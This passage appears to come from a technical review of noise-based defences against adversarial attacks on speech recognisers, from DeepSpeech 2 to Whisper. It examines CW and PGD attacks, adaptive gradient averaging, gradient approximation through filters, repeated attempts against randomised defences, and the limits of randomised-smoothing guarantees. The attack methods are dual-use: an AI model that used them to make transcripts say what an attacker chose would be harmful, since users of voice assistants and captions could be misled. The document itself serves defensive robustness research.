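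Where the speech has nine times the noise's power, ξ is 9 and the gain is 0.9, so the filter barely changes the sound. Where the speech has a tenth of the noise's power, ξ is 0.1 and the gain is about 0.09, so the filter cuts the amplitude to about one eleventh.

The difficulty is that the filter receives only the mixture and has to estimate ξ. Plapous, Marro and colleagues, in *A Two-Step Noise Reduction Technique*, a paper that Scalart co-wrote, describe the usual method. The filter measures the noise power λ(f) during pauses in the speech. It then combines two estimates of ξ, one from the previous frame after filtering and one from the current frame:

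$$\hat\xi(f,t)=\beta\,\frac{|\hat S(f,t-1)|^2}{\lambda(f)}+(1-\beta)\,\max\!\left(\frac{|X(f,t)|^2}{\lambda(f)}-1,\;0\right)$$

The weight β is typically 0.98, so the estimate relies mostly on the previous frame.

This protects against random peaks in the noise. In Gaussian noise, about one frequency value in 150 has at least five times the average power. For a peak of exactly five times the average, an estimate from the current frame alone would be ξ = 4, and the gain would be 0.8. Isolated peaks that pass through the filter sound like short whistles, an artefact called musical noise. If the previous frame contained no speech, the running estimate of ξ is only 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, and the gain is 0.07.

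But the start of a word also looks like a sudden peak. Suppose a loud vowel begins after a pause, with a total power 100 times that of the noise. In the first frame, the estimate of ξ is 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 and the gain is 0.66. In the second frame, the gain is already 0.98, so the filter is about one frame late. For a quieter sound, with ten times the noise power, the gain starts at 0.15 and doesn't exceed 0.8 until the fifth frame, when a short, soft consonant might already be over.

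*A Hybrid Classical-Learning Framework for Adaptive Decision Directed Speech Enhancement* (2026) also reports that the filter can attenuate weak speech too much when the noise is strong, and proposes a constrained version. Plapous and colleagues reduce the delay by computing the gain twice for each frame. The first gain gives a rough estimate of the speech in the current frame, which the filter uses instead of the previous frame to re-estimate ξ. When they removed the second step from a standard speech recognition front end, the recogniser mainly substituted and inserted more words in German digits recorded in cars. Olivier and Raj cite the 1996 filter, so a later version might lower the WER of their off-the-shelf defence.

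### Why a neural enhancer did worse

The defender's noise is ideal for a simple filter because it has the same average power at every frequency and at every moment. A measurement taken during a pause therefore remains valid throughout the recording, and the defender also knows the power in advance. Most noise is hard to estimate because it changes. For example, a measurement of street noise during a pause doesn't include the lorry that passes during the next word.

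Olivier and Raj tried several standard enhancement methods, and the ASNR filter worked best. One of the others was SEGAN, a neural network that works directly on the waveform. In *SEGAN*, Pascual, Bonafonte and Serrà (2017) trained it to turn noisy recordings into clean ones, using a second network as its opponent, as with WaveGAN. The training data contained ten types of noise, eight of them from a database of recordings made in real surroundings, at SNRs from 0 to 15 dB.

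In Pascual and colleagues' own tests, SEGAN beat a Wiener filter that also estimates the *a priori* SNR on four of five automatic measures of sound quality, and listeners preferred SEGAN in 53% of comparisons, against 23% for the filter. None of these measures is a WER, and audio that sounds better is not always easier to transcribe. Olivier and Raj compared the two methods by the WER of the whole system and found SEGAN worse, though their main comparison of designs gives no figures for SEGAN.

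They think the most likely reason is that SEGAN was trained to remove realistic noise, with no Gaussian noise in its training data. Retraining it might help, but they are not certain, because Pascual and colleagues argued that its advantage was in handling complex noise. *Comparative Study between Adversarial Networks and Classical Techniques for Speech Enhancement* (2019) gives some support to these doubts, since it tested a wider variety of conditions than the original SEGAN experiments and the Wiener filter remained competitive in several of them. SEGAN did well at 0 dB, where speech and noise are equally strong, but the noise in the 2021 defence is well below the level of the speech.

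### Training the recogniser on noise

Gaussian augmentation trains the recogniser to cope with the noise instead of removing it. Olivier and Raj first trained a DeepSpeech 2 model on the 960 hours of clean LibriSpeech recordings, then fine-tuned it for one pass through the data with noise added at the same sigma as in the defence. This took much less time than training on noisy speech from the beginning, and the results were as good or better.

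They did not fine-tune the Transformer, because training it takes a lot of compute. The table gives the WER on LibriSpeech's clean test set when the recogniser transcribes a single noisy copy, without voting.

| Recogniser and treatment | σ = 0.01 (%) | σ = 0.02 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 27 | 63 |
| DeepSpeech 2, ASNR filter | 17 | 33 |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise-trained | 11 | 16 |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise-trained, ASNR filter | 12 | 18 |
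| Transformer | 12 | 35 |
| Transformer, ASNR filter | 9.1 | 19 |

Without noise, DeepSpeech 2 had a WER of 9.7% and the Transformer had 5.7%. At the higher sigma, the filter removed nearly half of the errors for both recognisers, but training removed three quarters of the errors for DeepSpeech 2.

Using both brings no benefit. The WER was slightly higher with the filter than without it, although the combined model had been trained on audio that was both noisy and filtered. A plausible explanation is that the filter removes some weak speech along with the noise, while a network trained on noisy audio can still make some use of that speech. Olivier and Raj therefore recommend the filter only as a fallback for recognisers that can't be retrained.

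### Four ways of getting one transcript

The simplest rule is to transcribe only one noisy copy. A second is to choose the complete sentence that occurs most often. A third, for CTC models, is to average the network's scores for each frame over all the noisy copies and decode the average once. Averaging is possible because every copy has the same number of frames. The fourth is ROVER.

Olivier and Raj compared the four rules on DeepSpeech 2 without noise training or a filter:

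| Rule | Passes | σ = 0.01 (%) | σ = 0.02 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 27 | 63 |
| Most frequent sentence | 100 | 27 | 69 |
| Averaged scores | 100 | 25 | 62 |
| ROVER | 8 | 21 | 52 |
| ROVER | 16 | 20 | 50 |
| ROVER | 32 | 20 | 50 |

The sentence vote fails because the hundred transcripts are usually all different. At the higher sigma it does more harm than good, possibly because very short or empty transcripts are the most likely to occur twice. Olivier and Raj estimate that finding the most probable sentence reliably would take thousands of passes.

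Averaging helps only slightly. CTC models tend to give a letter a high score in just one or two frames, and noise may shift that peak by a frame. Averaging could then produce several low peaks that score below the blank symbol. This would explain why 100 averaged passes do worse than eight passes with ROVER, though Olivier and Raj did not investigate the cause.

Their own objection to averaging is that an attack can make a network extremely confident, and one extreme score can dominate an average. Suppose nine of ten noisy passes score the correct letter 2 higher than the attacker's letter, and the tenth scores the attacker's letter 30 higher. The attacker's letter then wins on average by (30 − 18)/10 = 1.2, but it would lose a vote nine to one because each pass gets one vote, however confident the network is.

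### Why more passes stop helping

Going from 16 to 32 passes left the WER unchanged at both noise levels. Voting over more passes can remove only the errors that vary from pass to pass.

If the correct word fills a slot in 60% of noisy passes and a single wrong word fills it in the other 40%, one pass is wrong 40% of the time. A vote over 15 passes is wrong about 21% of the time, and a vote over 31 passes about 13%. If the wrong word instead appears in 60% of passes, the error rate rises from 60% with one pass to 79% with 15 and 87% with 31. Adding passes makes the vote more likely to choose the word the network outputs most often under noise, even when that word is wrong.

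When slots of the second kind are about as common as slots of the first, the gains and losses from additional passes cancel. DeepSpeech 2 at the higher sigma gets so many words wrong in a single pass that the second kind must be common, which is consistent with the vote levelling off at 50%.

Transcripts from noisy passes differ a lot, but much of that difference is random scatter around the same errors. The amount of disagreement alone therefore doesn't show how much voting can improve accuracy.

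Disagreement also affects how ROVER should merge the transcripts. *Automatic Quality Estimation for ASR System Combination* (2017) compares several ways of ordering different systems' transcripts of recorded talks, and shows that the difference between them depended on how much the transcripts disagreed. Disagreement was below 20% on most segments, which partly hid the effect. With very noisy passes, disagreement is high, so order could matter more. But the usual precaution of starting with the most accurate system is impossible here, because every voter is the same recogniser. If the first copy produces a badly garbled transcript, ROVER has to align all the others to it.

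### Running time

The recogniser can save time by processing 16 copies in one batch, but the total computation is still about 16 times that of a single pass. Voting time was negligible with 16 copies, but voting becomes the bottleneck as the number grows. Olivier and Raj used an existing ROVER program that does not run on a graphics card, and its voting time rose faster than the number of transcripts. They consider more than about 50 transcripts impractical, and the public program forbids larger numbers by default.

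Stuner, Chatelain and Paquet (2017) discuss the same problem in *LV-ROVER* for handwriting recognition, where developers also use ROVER. Finding the best joint alignment of many texts is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Stuner and colleagues give a formula in which the computation needed for ROVER's approximate alignment is proportional to the number of transcripts, but they assume that ROVER aligns each transcript to one fixed reference.

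In Fiscus's procedure the network grows, because every transcript can add new slots and competing words. This probably explains the measured times. In the extreme case where each transcript adds the same amount to the network, combining 16 transcripts takes 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 units of work and combining 32 takes 528, almost four times as many. Noisy passes that each contain different mistakes would come closer to this case than good transcripts that mostly agree.

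Olivier and Raj think the growth is most likely unavoidable with this algorithm, but a different alignment method can avoid it. Stuner and colleagues built LV-ROVER to combine hundreds of transcripts. It keeps only the transcripts with the most common number of words, compares them position by position, and then prefers words found in a dictionary. The computation for its alignment grows only in proportion to the number of transcripts.

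It is less clear that this would suit noisy speech. If a transcript is missing one word and has an extra word elsewhere, it has the right number of words, but every word between the two errors is in the wrong position. Greater speed alone would also help little, because the WER of the 2021 defence had already stopped falling at 16 passes.

Stuner and colleagues got their voters in a way that might be more useful here, by saving 454 versions of their networks at different points during only four training runs. These voters have different parameters, so they should make fewer of the same errors than repeated passes of one network, and they need little extra training. But each version would have to be kept in memory or loaded in turn, and nobody seems to have combined this method with noise as a defence for speech.

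### Accuracy on unattacked speech

The defence adds noise to every recording because it can't detect which ones contain an attack. Its clean WER is therefore measured by running the whole procedure on noisy copies of ordinary speech. The table compares the complete designs, which all use 16 passes and ROVER, to the same recognisers without a defence.

| Design | No defence (%) | σ = 0.01 (%) | σ = 0.02 (%) |
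|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, DeepSpeech 2 | 9.7 | 9 | 12 |
| Off-the-shelf, DeepSpeech 2 | 9.7 | 14 | 26 |
| Off-the-shelf, Transformer | 5.7 | 8.1 | 15 |

In each of these designs, ROVER removed between about a tenth and a quarter of the errors left after training or filtering. For the trained defence, it lowered WER from 11% to 9% at the lower sigma and from 16% to 12% at the higher.

With the lower sigma, the trained defence is slightly more accurate than the undefended recogniser. This does not mean that noise improves recognition, because only the defended model had an extra round of training and 16 votes. With the same extras but no noise, the undefended recogniser might well do better than 9.7%.

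The defence appears to reduce accuracy more on the 100 recordings that Olivier and Raj used for their attacks than on the full test set. With the trained defence, DeepSpeech 2's clean WER on these recordings rose from 8% to 11% at the lower sigma and 14% at the higher. With the off-the-shelf defence, it rose to 17% and 31%. On the full set, the trained defence at the lower sigma did not raise WER at all. The subset probably contains only a few speakers, and a fixed sigma would also have affected them more if they were quieter than average. The full test set gives the better estimate, but the difference suggests that some users would lose considerably more accuracy than others.

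The off-the-shelf Transformer has the lowest WER of any design at σ = 0.01, but its recogniser was also the best before any defence was added. It makes about 40% more errors at the lower σ than it does undefended, and more than two and a half times as many at the higher σ. Olivier and Raj acknowledge that practical applications of the off-the-shelf version may need the lower noise level.

Noise training would probably reduce this loss. At the higher sigma, the noise-trained DeepSpeech 2 makes fewer than half as many errors as the off-the-shelf version.

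## The 2021 defence under attack

With noise training, the 2021 defence reduces accuracy on ordinary speech only a little. Its benefit depends on how well it resists an attacker who knows about it. Olivier and Raj attacked it on the first 100 recordings of LibriSpeech's clean test set, mostly with DeepSpeech 2 as the recogniser. Their adaptive attacker knows the recogniser, the filter and sigma, and averages 16 gradients at each step.

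The table gives the results for the CW attack, which searches for the quietest perturbation that makes the recogniser output a chosen sentence. The last column converts the SNR into a ratio of average amplitudes.

| Defence | WER against attacker's sentence (%) | SNR the attack needed (dB) | Speech amplitude ÷ perturbation amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27 | 22 |
| MP3 compression | 3 | 16 | 6.3 |
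| Trained, σ = 0.01 | 8 | 14 | 5.0 |
| Off-the-shelf, σ = 0.01 | 4 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Trained, σ = 0.02 | 6 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Off-the-shelf, σ = 0.02 | 6 | 5 | 1.8 |

CW succeeded against every version. The WER against the true sentence was 100% throughout, and the recogniser output the attacker's sentence with at most eight errors per hundred words. The defence only made the attack louder, and against the trained version at the higher sigma, the perturbation had to be about nine times as large as against the undefended recogniser.

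All four versions brought the SNR well below the 20 to 25 dB at which a listener would start to notice the noise. Olivier and Raj add that the noise remains very audible at the higher sigma even when the Imperceptible attack refines it, but they report no listening test.

Speech with an average amplitude of 0.05 is 14 dB above noise with a sigma of 0.01 and 8 dB above noise with a sigma of 0.02. CW needed the same two SNRs against the trained version. The exact match is partly luck, since recordings vary in volume, but it suggests the attack had to be roughly as loud as the defender's noise.

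At the lower sigma, the trained version gained only 2 dB over MP3 compression, which needs a single pass and had a clean WER of 9%. Sixteen passes would be hard to justify if CW were the only threat.

### Ruining the transcript

The difference from MP3 is clearer under PGD, which is meant only to cause errors. Olivier and Raj limited the noise to keep the SNR at or above a chosen value. The table gives the WER against the true sentence at each minimum SNR.

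| Defence | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MP3 compression | 59 | 71 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained, σ = 0.01 | 31 | 43 | 59 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained, σ = 0.02 | 34 | 46 | 60 | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Off-the-shelf, σ = 0.01 | 34 | 46 | 60 | 70 | 92 | 100 |
| Off-the-shelf, σ = 0.02 | 40 | 46 | 56 | 71 | 83 | 100 |

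At 25 dB the undefended transcript was worthless. The defended transcripts had a WER of 56% to 60%, which is a large improvement, but with more than half their words wrong they were still of little use.

Olivier and Raj conclude that the defence succeeds against all attacks using inaudible distortion. This is fair for CW, which had to become audible to succeed, but too strong for PGD. Under a 35 dB perturbation, well below what they expect a person to hear, the trained version got about a third of the words wrong, compared with roughly a tenth without an attack. An attacker could therefore spoil a set of captions without anyone hearing the perturbation.

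For the trained version, doubling sigma barely changed the WER under PGD. It rose slightly at 35, 30 and 25 dB and fell slightly at 20 dB. The extra noise helped only under CW, where the attacker needed another 6 dB.

Olivier and Raj also ran PGD against the off-the-shelf defence on their Transformer, which they adapted from Espresso. They ran no targeted attack on it because they knew of no available implementation. Żelasko and colleagues ran the Imperceptible attack on their own Espresso model that year, so a targeted attack on the Transformer version was possible. It is still unknown how loud that attack would have to be.

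### What each component contributes

The complete defence combines random noise, a way of coping with that noise, and a vote. Olivier and Raj also attacked versions without some of these parts. Each table cell gives the figure for σ = 0.01, then for σ = 0.02. "Training only" means the recogniser was trained on noisy speech but receives the recording without added noise.

| Components | Clean WER (%) | PGD, 35 dB (%) | PGD, 25 dB (%) | Attacker's sentence under CW (%) | SNR for CW (dB) |
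|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 12 / 13 | 50 / 46 | 82 / 83 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 15 |
| Noise | 34 / 72 | 58 / 79 | 84 / 87 | 13 / 12 | 15 / 10 |
| Noise, ROVER | 29 / 62 | 51 / 72 | 81 / 84 | 7 / 7 | 15 / 10 |
| Noise, filter | 23 / 41 | 35 / 44 | 60 / 62 | 11 / 13 | 10 / 5 |
| Noise, filter, ROVER | 20 / 36 | 34 / 40 | 60 / 56 | 4 / 6 | 10 / 5 |
| Noise, training | 11 / 19 | 30 / 35 | 57 / 64 | 11 / 9 | 14 / 8 |
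| Noise, training, ROVER | 9 / 14 | 31 / 34 | 59 / 60 | 8 / 6 | 14 / 8 |

Noise alone made CW much harder, lowering the SNR from 27 dB to 15 or 10 dB. But it was a poor defence against PGD, because the recogniser transcribed noisy speech poorly. At the higher sigma, the WER was already 72% without an attack and rose to 79% under a 35 dB attack, compared with 63% under the same attack with no defence.

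Training alone is a surprisingly good defence against CW. It uses one pass and no randomness, yet at the higher sigma the attacker needed 15 dB, close to the 14 dB for the complete trained defence at the lower sigma. It did much worse under PGD, with a WER above 80% at 25 dB. The benefits of training and noise overlap. At the lower sigma, training alone made CW 8 dB louder and noise alone made it 12 dB louder, but both together made it only 13 dB louder.

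For a recogniser without noise training, the ASNR filter cut the clean WER sharply and made the CW attack another 5 dB louder at both levels, about 1.8 times the amplitude. Noise training cut the clean WER further, but made the attack only 1 or 2 dB louder than noise alone did.

ROVER mainly restores accuracy on ordinary speech. When added to noise and the filter at the lower sigma, it reduced the clean WER from 23% to 20% but changed the WER under PGD by at most one point at any noise limit. CW still needed 10 dB. With noise training, the voted transcripts under PGD were sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than those from a single pass. The test used only 100 recordings, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

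Voting helped more at the higher sigma, probably because louder noise causes more errors that vary from pass to pass, and a vote can remove these whether or not anyone is attacking. With the filter, voting lowered the WER under PGD by 1 to 9 points at every limit from 35 to 15 dB. With noise training, the gain was at most 4 points. Using DeepSpeech 2's confidence scores in the vote brought no improvement.

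Under CW, voting helped the attacker. In all six pairs of designs with and without ROVER, the planted sentence had fewer errors when ROVER was used. With noise and the filter at the lower sigma, its WER fell from 11% to 4%. Once most passes contain the attacker's words, the remaining mistakes are scattered, and ROVER corrects them as it does in ordinary speech.

### Did the filter resist the attack or mislead it?

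The 5 dB gain from the filter needs a closer look, because Olivier and Raj used the straight-through estimator instead of the filter's true gradient.

The filter multiplies a small change to the audio by roughly its gain G before the change reaches the recogniser, but the straight-through estimator replaces G with 1. Where G is 0.1, the estimated effect of a change is ten times too large, and the attack uses part of its loudness on sound that the filter then removes.

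A simplified calculation suggests how much this might matter. Suppose the filter passes 56% of the sound unchanged and blocks the rest, and the recogniser is equally sensitive to all of it. An attacker who spreads the perturbation evenly loses 44% of its effect and needs 1/0.56 ≈ 1.8 times the amplitude required without the filter, or 5 dB more. An attacker who uses only the part that gets through needs 1/√0.56 ≈ 1.3 times, or 2.5 dB more. Half of the defence's apparent gain would come from the attacker putting noise where the filter blocks it. Real filters and recognisers don't fit these assumptions neatly, so the true share could be higher or lower.

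Published advice on testing defences only partly supports the approximation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says it often works for denoising steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) supports it when the denoiser's output is close to its input, but recommends building a differentiable version of the step where possible. The ASNR filter's output is not close to its input during pauses or at weak frequencies, where the filter can cut the amplitude to a tenth.

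A differentiable version of the filter looks feasible, because its formulas use ordinary arithmetic and one maximum, which standard software can differentiate almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker can often defeat a smooth preprocessing step by using gradients through the step and the network together.

An attacker sometimes has a practical reason to avoid the exact gradient. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses the same approximation for a diffusion model because exact gradients take so much time and memory, and acknowledges that the approximation ignores the effect of the cleaning step. A classical filter is small enough that this reason does not apply.

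Until someone repeats the attack with true gradients, the 14 and 8 dB for the trained version are more reliable than the 10 and 5 dB for the off-the-shelf version. The trained version has no filter, so the attack doesn't need to approximate gradients. The off-the-shelf version's apparent advantage under CW may be partly or wholly due to the weaker attack.

### What the gradient averaging test covers

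The only part of the attack that Olivier and Raj switched on and off was the averaging of gradients. Averaging raised the WER at every limit where it was not already 100%:

| Attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient per step | 29 | 39 | 54 | 66 | 90 | 100 |
| 16 gradients per step | 34 | 46 | 60 | 70 | 92 | 100 |

Averaging 16 gradients cuts their random part to about a quarter. Averaging 64 would halve it again, so the attack could still have gained from more averaging.

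It is also unclear which version of the defence these figures describe. The paper's table labels them as the trained defence at σ = 0.02, but the text gives σ = 0.01. The second row doesn't match the main results for the trained defence at either sigma, but it is identical at all six limits to the row for the off-the-shelf defence at σ = 0.01. If that is what Olivier and Raj tested, the comparison doesn't show how well averaging works against the trained version.

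The clean WERs are inconsistent too. For the same 100 recordings, the paper's table of CW results and its table of components disagree on three of the four complete designs:

| Design | Clean WER in the CW table (%) | Clean WER in the component table (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, σ = 0.01 | 11 | 9 |
| Trained, σ = 0.02 | 14 | 14 |
| Off-the-shelf, σ = 0.01 | 17 | 20 |
| Off-the-shelf, σ = 0.02 | 31 | 36 |

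The two tables have the same CW results and differ only in the clean figures. New random noise would change the WER a little from run to run, but a gap of five points seems too large for that alone. Depending on the table, the trained defence at the lower sigma adds either three errors per hundred words on these recordings or only one. The comparison of components is more reliable because all its figures come from one table.

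### Trying the same recording again

Attackers can also exploit randomness in a defence, which the 2021 tests did not cover. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly. If the defence makes random choices, as PVP does when it picks a format, an input that failed once may work on the next try. If the defence resists a particular input with probability p, it resists all N independent attempts with probability pᴺ.

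Suppose a recording produces the attacker's sentence in only 5% of attempts. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who can replay a command to a voice assistant could therefore use a quieter perturbation than one that works reliably. The vote makes this harder by reducing the variation between attempts, but some variation remains even with sixteen passes.

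A defender can prevent such retries by using the same noise every time. In tests on small images, Lucas and colleagues found that fixed noise was about as robust as fresh noise when the defence took a vote over roughly five noisy copies, even if the attacker knew the noise and could compute a perturbation for it. They conclude that the protection came from combining several outputs, not from unpredictability.

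That conclusion may not hold for speech. In the 2021 results, one noisy pass of the noise-trained recogniser resisted PGD about as well as a vote over sixteen, so the protection can't have come from the vote. Some of it came from training, but adding a single random draw of noise at recognition time still lowered the WER under a 35 dB attack from 50% to 30% at the lower sigma. An attacker who knew that draw might undo much of the improvement. Running the attack with fixed, known noise on one pass and then on sixteen would settle this and make the measurements repeatable.

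### What the mathematics guarantees

Tests can only show that particular attacks failed. Randomised smoothing also comes with a theorem that covers every perturbation up to a certain size, whatever method the attacker uses. For a classifier that returns its top label on a fraction p of noisy copies, with p above one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that this label remains the most frequent one for any perturbation with a total size ‖δ‖₂ below

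$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28.

The proof looks for the classifier on which a perturbation of a given size would do the most damage. This turns out to be one whose labels meet at a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the input straight towards that boundary lowers the probability of the original label from p to

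$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the theorem holds without assumptions about the network or the ASNR filter.

A recogniser has no fixed list of labels, so Olivier and Raj reduce transcription to two, good and bad. They pick a reference sentence s, such as the ROVER output for the unattacked recording, and a threshold k. A noisy pass is good if its transcript's WER against s is below k. If a fraction p of passes are good, more than half will still be good under any perturbation smaller than R. The reference s need not be what the speaker said, so if the noisy transcripts cluster around a wrong sentence, the theorem guarantees that most of them will stay close to that sentence.

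### How small the guarantee is

Take ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second, with an average amplitude of 0.05. The recording has 160,000 samples and a total size ‖x‖₂ of 0.05 × √160,000 = 20. With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.9,

$$R=0.02\times1.28\approx0.026,\qquad 20\log_{10}\frac{20}{0.026}\approx58\ \text{dB}$$

This allows an average change of about 0.00006 per sample across the whole recording, or about two steps on the 65,536-level scale of ordinary 16-bit audio.

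The quietest PGD attack in the 2021 tests, at 35 dB, had about 14 times the largest amplitude this guarantee covers. The CW perturbation that defeated the trained version, at 8 dB, had about 300 times that amplitude. The guarantee therefore covers none of the protection that Olivier and Raj measured.

The gap arises because R is only about one or two σ in total, while the defender's noise has an amplitude of σ on every sample, or about 400σ in total over 160,000 samples. The theorem must hold for the worst function that fits the observed p, and a real recogniser is evidently much less fragile than that.

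A higher p helps only a little. For the theorem to cover a 35 dB attack on this recording, fewer than one in 10⁷⁰ noisy passes could be bad. The defender also has to estimate p from a finite number of passes. Cohen and colleagues calculate that proving a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 passes, all with the same result. Even then, the guarantee for this recording would reach only 48 dB. With sixteen passes, all with the same result, the radius at that confidence is 0.38σ, or 68 dB.

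Olivier and Raj did not compute a guarantee for any recording, because tens of thousands of passes per sentence took too long on their graphics card. A faster recogniser would make the calculation possible, but the guarantee would not be much larger. Park and colleagues ran 10,000 passes per recording on one-second spoken keywords at σ = 0.02 and obtained a median guarantee of 66 dB. This corresponds to a radius of 3.2σ, the largest that 10,000 passes can support at their confidence level, which means that the typical recording received the same label on every pass.

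Longer recordings are harder to protect, because the total size of the speech grows with length while R stays the same. The same calculation for thirty seconds gives about 63 dB, even if p stays at 0.9. Cohen and colleagues note that higher-resolution images allow more noise, because the same object covers more pixels. Extra seconds of speech don't help in this way, because they contain new words and no further evidence about the old ones.

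### Why the guarantee does not cover the vote

The theorem for speech applies to the transcripts of individual noisy passes, but the user receives the ROVER output. The vote can therefore produce the attacker's sentence even when more than half of the passes are nearly correct.

Suppose the true sentence and the attacker's sentence have ten words each and differ in every position. Under attack, 49% of passes output the attacker's sentence. The other 51% are correct except for one word each, which the attacker's word replaces, and these errors are spread evenly over the ten positions. More than half of the passes then have a WER of only 10%, so with a threshold slightly above 10% the guarantee holds. But in every slot, the attacker's word has a share of

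$$0.49+0.51\times0.10\approx0.54$$

With enough passes, ROVER outputs the attacker's sentence without an error. In each slot, the true word gets only 46% of the votes and the attacker's word gets 49%, so the attacker would win even if the wrong words in the good passes were all different.

This is an artificial case, and the 2021 experiments did not test for anything like it. It can happen because requiring "more than half" of the passes to be good is too weak a condition for a vote on words. A stricter condition would give some protection. Suppose at least 90% of passes keep a WER of at most 10% under attack, and ROVER aligns them perfectly, with no missing or extra words. The true word can lose its majority in a slot only if at least half of all passes get it wrong. Passes above the 10% WER limit can supply at most 10 of those 50 percentage points, so passes within the limit must supply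 at least 40. Those passes contain too few errors to do that in more than 22.5% of the slots.

The attacker could then change some words but not the whole sentence. To keep 90% of passes good under attack, the defender needs more than 90% to be good without one. If that share is 99%, the radius is σ × (2.33 − 1.28), or about 0.021, which corresponds to 60 dB for the ten-second recording.

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, offer a guarantee on the combined output itself. Their method works for any type of output with a distance measure, which for transcripts could be the number of word edits. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and returns the output with the smallest median distance to the others. Their theorem limits how far any perturbation up to a chosen size can move this output. Their experiments covered sets and images but not transcripts.

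For speech, the limit would probably be loose. To cover a perturbation of 1.28σ (again 58 dB for the ten-second recording), the method finds the distance within which about 90% of the noisy outputs lie, with a small allowance for sampling error. The standard version guarantees that the output moves no more than three times that distance. If 90% of the transcripts were within four words of the chosen one, an attacker might still be able to change twelve words, more than half of a twenty-word sentence. The output is also always one of the noisy transcripts, so a developer who adopted this method would lose the word-by-word merging that lowers the clean WER.

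## Whisper and other current recognisers

The 2021 experiments used two recognisers, DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer, trained on 960 hours of read English. OpenAI trained the first English-only versions of Whisper on 438,000 hours of transcribed speech and the multilingual versions on another 243,000 hours, much of it noisy audio from the web. Whisper might suit a defence that adds noise, because it can already transcribe noisy speech. The ASNR filter might help it little, since Olivier and Raj recommend the filter only for recognisers that a developer can't retrain on noise.

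### Random noise and adversarial noise

In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked every size of Whisper. They compared it with a Transformer from the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain, trained only on LibriSpeech. The table gives WERs for that model and three multilingual versions of Whisper. The white noise in the third column was as strong as the speech, and its amplitude was about 56 times that of the PGD perturbation in the last column.

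| Recogniser | Clean (%) | White noise, 0 dB (%) | PGD, 35 dB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 2.4 | 89.1 | 75.9 |
| Whisper base | 3.4 | 77.9 | 90.3 |
| Whisper small | 2.0 | 52.0 | 75.4 |
| Whisper large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 45.3 |

Whisper small and the SpeechBrain model are similar in size and about equally accurate on clean speech. White noise degraded Whisper small much less than the SpeechBrain model, but PGD degraded both equally. Training on a huge and varied collection made Whisper tolerant of random noise without making it harder to attack.

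Targeted attacks succeeded less often. The usual CW attack worked poorly on the first token of Whisper's output, so Olivier and Raj gave that token more weight in the loss. The modified attack produced the exact target sentence for 53% to 82% of recordings, depending on the size of the multilingual model, and for all recordings with the SpeechBrain model. They used only 17 recordings, so each one changes the rate by about six percentage points.

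### Adding noise to Whisper's input

In the same work, Olivier and Raj briefly tested randomised smoothing on Whisper base. They did no noise training and used no filter.

| Defence | Clean WER (%) | PGD, 40 dB (%) | PGD, 35 dB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6 | 21.4 | 35.6 |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 |

At the lower sigma, noise removed more than half of the errors under attack but nearly tripled those on ordinary speech. The resulting error rates are close to the 12% and 34% that the complete 2021 defence, with noise training and a vote, achieved at the same sigma. The comparison is rough because the recordings and attacks differ. The 2022 attack took 200 steps instead of 50 and limited the perturbation's total size instead of its size at each sample.

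It is unclear whether the Whisper figures include ROVER voting. Olivier and Raj call the method a state-of-the-art defence, which could mean the complete 2021 version, but they describe only adding Gaussian noise and mention neither ROVER nor a number of passes. They more likely used a single pass. If so, voting might still help. A gain like the one ROVER brought in 2021 would lower Whisper base's clean WER from 9.6% to somewhere between 7% and 9%.

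They also don't say whether the attack averaged gradients over several draws of the noise. Averaging strengthened the attack in 2021, so an attacker who used it here might do more damage than the table shows.

The higher sigma made every figure worse. The attack added fewer errors, about 19 points at 35 dB instead of 26, but the noise had already caused more errors than this saved. Whisper base seems to lose accuracy quickly at these noise levels. A sigma of 0.03 gives an SNR of about 4 dB for speech with an average amplitude of 0.05, and the WER was 77.9% at 0 dB.

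More noise might still be worthwhile against a targeted attack, as it was in 2021. Olivier and Raj had a working targeted attack on Whisper in 2022, but they do not report testing it against the smoothed model. They suggest larger Whisper models might do better with smoothing. The white-noise results support this, since Whisper large made fewer than half as many errors as Whisper base at 0 dB.

They caution that the guarantee behind smoothing applies only to perturbations with a limited total size, which includes their PGD attack but not every attack in the literature. Even for PGD, the guarantee covers only perturbations far quieter than those they tested. Some attacks do not add noise to the waveform. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026) describes one that gave Whisper-small a WER of 57% to 79% with each of eight defences, while people who transcribed the same audio had a WER of 5.47%.

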